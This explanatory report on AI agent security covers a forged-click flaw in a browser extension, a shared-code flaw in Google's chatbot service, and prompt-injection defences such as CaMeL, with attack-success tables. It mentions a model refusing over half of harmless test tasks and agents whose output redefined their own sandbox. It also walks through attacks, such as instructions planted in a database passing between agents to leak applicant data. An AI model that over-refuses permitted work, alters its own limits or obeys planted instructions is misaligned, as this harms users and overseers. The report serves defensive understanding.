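In July 2026 two security firms published flaws in AI products that an attacker could exploit without persuading a model of anything. Manifold Security found one in Claude for Chrome, an Anthropic browser extension that lets Claude read pages and act in accounts where the user is already logged in. The extension offered nine preset tasks and started one after a click in the right place, without checking that it came from a person, so another extension in the same browser could fake the click. The Hacker News (2026) reports that three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar.

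Anthropic had written these nine tasks. In May it had limited outside requests to them, after the security firm LayerX showed that a rogue extension could take control of Claude. That was an improvement, since attackers could no longer send Claude their own instructions. But Claude had no reason to refuse a task that Anthropic had written and the user appeared to have chosen. TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'* reports that the attack worked with every Claude model Manifold tried, as one would expect from a fault in the extension.

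By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but a mode called "Act without asking" skipped this step. Manifold scored the flaw 7.7 on the CVSS scale in the default mode and 9.6 in the other. The attack also required the victim to have a malicious or compromised extension installed, so a stranger could not carry it out just by sending an email.

Manifold reported the flaw on May 21. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem. Manifold suggested a one-line fix, but The Hacker News examined the version released on July 7 and found the check still missing. There was no patch as of July 14.

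Manifold classified the attack as indirect prompt injection, which stretches the term because the attacker supplies no instructions and only triggers one of Anthropic's own instructions. An operator who took the label literally might look for a better filter, but there would be no attacker instructions for it to remove.

The other flaw was in Dialogflow CX, a Google service that companies use to build customer service chatbots. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) explains that developers could add their own code to a chatbot, and that Google ran the code for all such chatbots in a project in one shared environment. Someone allowed to edit one of these chatbots could tamper with the others, read customers' conversations and make a chatbot send any message, such as a request to log in again.

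To exploit the Google chatbot flaw, an attacker needed editing rights, which in practice meant being an insider or using a stolen developer account. The Hacker News (2026) contrasts the flaw with Reprompt, SearchLeak and ForcedLeak, which all involved fooling a model. Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google finished fixing it in June 2026. Varonis knew of no criminal use, and Google told Axios that it had "no known indication of customer compromise" (*Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*).

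A customer could not have distinguished a message planted this way from the chatbot's own reply. A screenshot of it would have looked like proof that someone had tricked the model, even though the model had not written it. Google's logs did not record the tampering, so the operator might also have blamed the model.

In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) groups the Claude for Chrome flaw with three other reports from July and argues that all four share one flaw. An agent with access to someone's accounts can indeed do more harm than one that only talks. But Constantin's explanation, that access makes a model's mistakes exploitable, doesn't fit the forged clicks, because Claude made no mistake there and a better model would have carried out the task too.

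### What each remedy guarantees

Instructions, training and filters make attacks less likely to succeed. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such filter, a small model that reads the user's request alongside the outside text and removes instructions that don't belong. Having the request helps it keep harmless instructions, such as the items on a to-do list. On average across several benchmarks, the filter cut attack success rates from over 40% to about 2% and reduced usefulness by about 1%.

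An operator can add such a filter without changing the model or redesigning the agent. But Wang and colleagues concede that the most sophisticated attacks may still get through, and they did not test attacks that a program refines automatically. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch "95% of attacks", a rate he calls a failing grade in web security.

A sound permission check can rule out a particular action, and narrow access limits the loss. For example, an agent that can open only one customer's record can't leak other customers' records, whatever it reads.

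These guarantees also hold only if the agent can't change its own limits. Fogel described attacks in which an agent's output redefined the boundaries of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The operator therefore has to keep the rules somewhere the agent can't edit.

David C suggests deciding what to restrict by imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct use of the agent's tools. Customers at the Journal could have set their own prices, and a stranger could have sent the reset link for someone else's Instagram account to any address. An operator can work this out without guessing how anyone might persuade the model. David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries and the failures may reveal them.

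### CaMeL: commands in one place, outside text in another

Some designs are meant to guarantee that outside text can't add commands. The best known is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on Willison's 2023 idea and uses two models for different tasks.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to find the notes from a meeting and send a summary to a colleague. A planning model receives the request and descriptions of the available tools, but never the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the result. A second model reads the notes and writes the summary, but it has no tools. Ordinary code runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can block the program from sending private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

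If an attacker has planted text in the notes telling the second model to email a stranger, the model may obey it, but the worst it can do is write a bad summary, because the program has no step that emails a stranger and the notes can't add one. If the program contains a choice, such as sending an alert only if a deadline has passed, the notes can still affect which of the planned steps runs.

The guarantee weakens when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the database passed harmlessly through the first two agents. But the coordinating agent included the database text in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the applicants' details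 to an outsider.

The researchers' solution gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the receiving planner can't see the data. The system's code blocks any instruction that contains text from a tool. The researchers then ran 949 attacks against each of five models in each set-up.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with separate channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
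| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement came from two older models. Flash Lite completed only 27.8% of ordinary tasks and may have been unable to carry out many of the attacks, so its low rate without protection is probably not a sign of strength. Fable 5 refused more than half of the harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the test with attacks, and this caution may also have lowered its rate. Peters-Gill and colleagues also warn that GPT-5.5's rate of zero may be specific to the attacks in this benchmark and that stronger ones might succeed.

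The defenses made the agents substantially less useful. On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. The separate channels lowered the success rate by a further 3.2 points across all five models. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. Unlike an ordinary agent, a CaMeL agent that finds an unexpected gap in the records can look elsewhere only if its program already provides for that gap.

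The trade-off looks worse in *SPA* (2026), which tested a related design that blocks untrusted data from reaching sensitive tools. The design stopped every attack in 949 runs, but only four had succeeded without it, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. Few operators would accept that loss unless a single successful attack could be disastrous.

*INFUSE* (2026) tested simplified versions of CaMeL and of Progent, which restricts what each tool may do. It found no clear security benefit from either, while a defence built into the model did help. The simplified CaMeL kept the fixed policy but left out the separate reading model and program runner, so the result is stronger evidence against partial copies than against the full design.

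### Is the cost as high as it looks?

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons are unfair because tests usually let the unprotected agent act freely, whereas a careful company would make it ask a person before every consequential action. A protected agent needs to ask only when code can't establish that an action is safe.

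The paper introducing Prudentia, a protected agent design, counts the tasks that agents completed without any human approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the unprotected agent completed 24.3% of tasks this way, and Prudentia completed 59.1%. Prudentia's planner is given the security rules, so it can look for a route that doesn't break them. It can also request a person's approval for a whole document once, instead of for each of ten actions based on it.

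The comparison is persuasive for companies that require approvals, but many companies buy an agent to avoid approvals. For a company that would otherwise let its agent act freely, the lost tasks are still a real drawback. o3-mini is also an old model, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

These designs also can't separate data from commands when the user wants the agent to obey a document. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), researchers ran CaMeL with its policy checks switched off and asked it to follow the instructions in a file. The planner wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file requested, and an attack got through. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. The paper reports that another design, Randori, was almost perfectly secure without this loss. It also reports that several independent designs had trouble with the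 same kind of request, which suggests a limit of the whole approach.

A more basic limit is that CaMeL and Prudentia treat the user's instructions as trusted. They would help against EchoLeak or a hostile web form, but not against a customer who lies to a shopkeeper or a thief who asks for someone else's password. To prevent those cases, the operator has to write rules for its own business about what each user may do.

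### Unsolved or manageable?

Fogel calls prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem, and David C thinks it may never be fully removed. Both arguments rest on how models process text, not on how often attacks succeed today. David C fears a repeat of SQL injection. Researchers described it in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010 after companies had built the flaw into many websites, and it became rare only after a decade of breaches led to safer defaults. Companies are now adding language models to their products just as quickly, but they have no equally complete fix to adopt later.

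Anthropic makes the strongest case that companies can manage the problem with several layers of defence. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes three layers in the company's browser extension, which was still in beta when Manifold published its findings. Anthropic trains Claude on a growing library of attacks. Detectors scan web content and warn Claude about suspicious passages. A classifier then compares each proposed action with the user's request and blocks any that don't match.

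Anthropic tested the extension with attacks from professional testers and counted only those that reached the model. Without the extra layers, 17.6% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against the newer Opus 5. With the layers, none succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios. The layers have also improved, since the best ones available in November 2025 only reduced Opus 4.5's rate to 16.7%.

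This is rapid progress, but Anthropic calls prompt injection "a moving target", and its results show that a model that resists every attack in one test can still fail against stronger ones. The company retired its previous test because no attack in it worked on the newer models, even without extra safeguards. Opus 5 was one of those models, and the stronger attacks in the replacement test succeeded against it 3.8% of the time.

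The two sides therefore agree more than their wording suggests. Anthropic doesn't claim to have eliminated the problem, and Fogel and David C both recommend measures to reduce the damage. They differ mainly on how much an operator can safely entrust to an agent that people will sometimes fool.

Whether a failure rate is acceptable depends on how much damage one successful attack can do. A shop could tolerate an agent that wrongly grants one refund in a thousand, much as it tolerates some shoplifting, if code caps each refund. The same rate would be unacceptable for an agent that could email out the whole customer database at once. Better models and filters can make the first agent cheaper to run, but the second needs narrower access, however well it scores on tests.

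Layers built from models can also share a weakness, as the vending machine and its supervisor did when they accepted the same forged papers. A classifier that compares actions with the user's request works only if it has the user's real request. A forged click would make the attacker's choice look like the user's, so the classifier would find no mismatch. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention the forged clicks, but it introduces automatic approval of actions that Claude judges safe. In July, the need for the user's approval had been the main obstacle to a forged click reaching the inbox.
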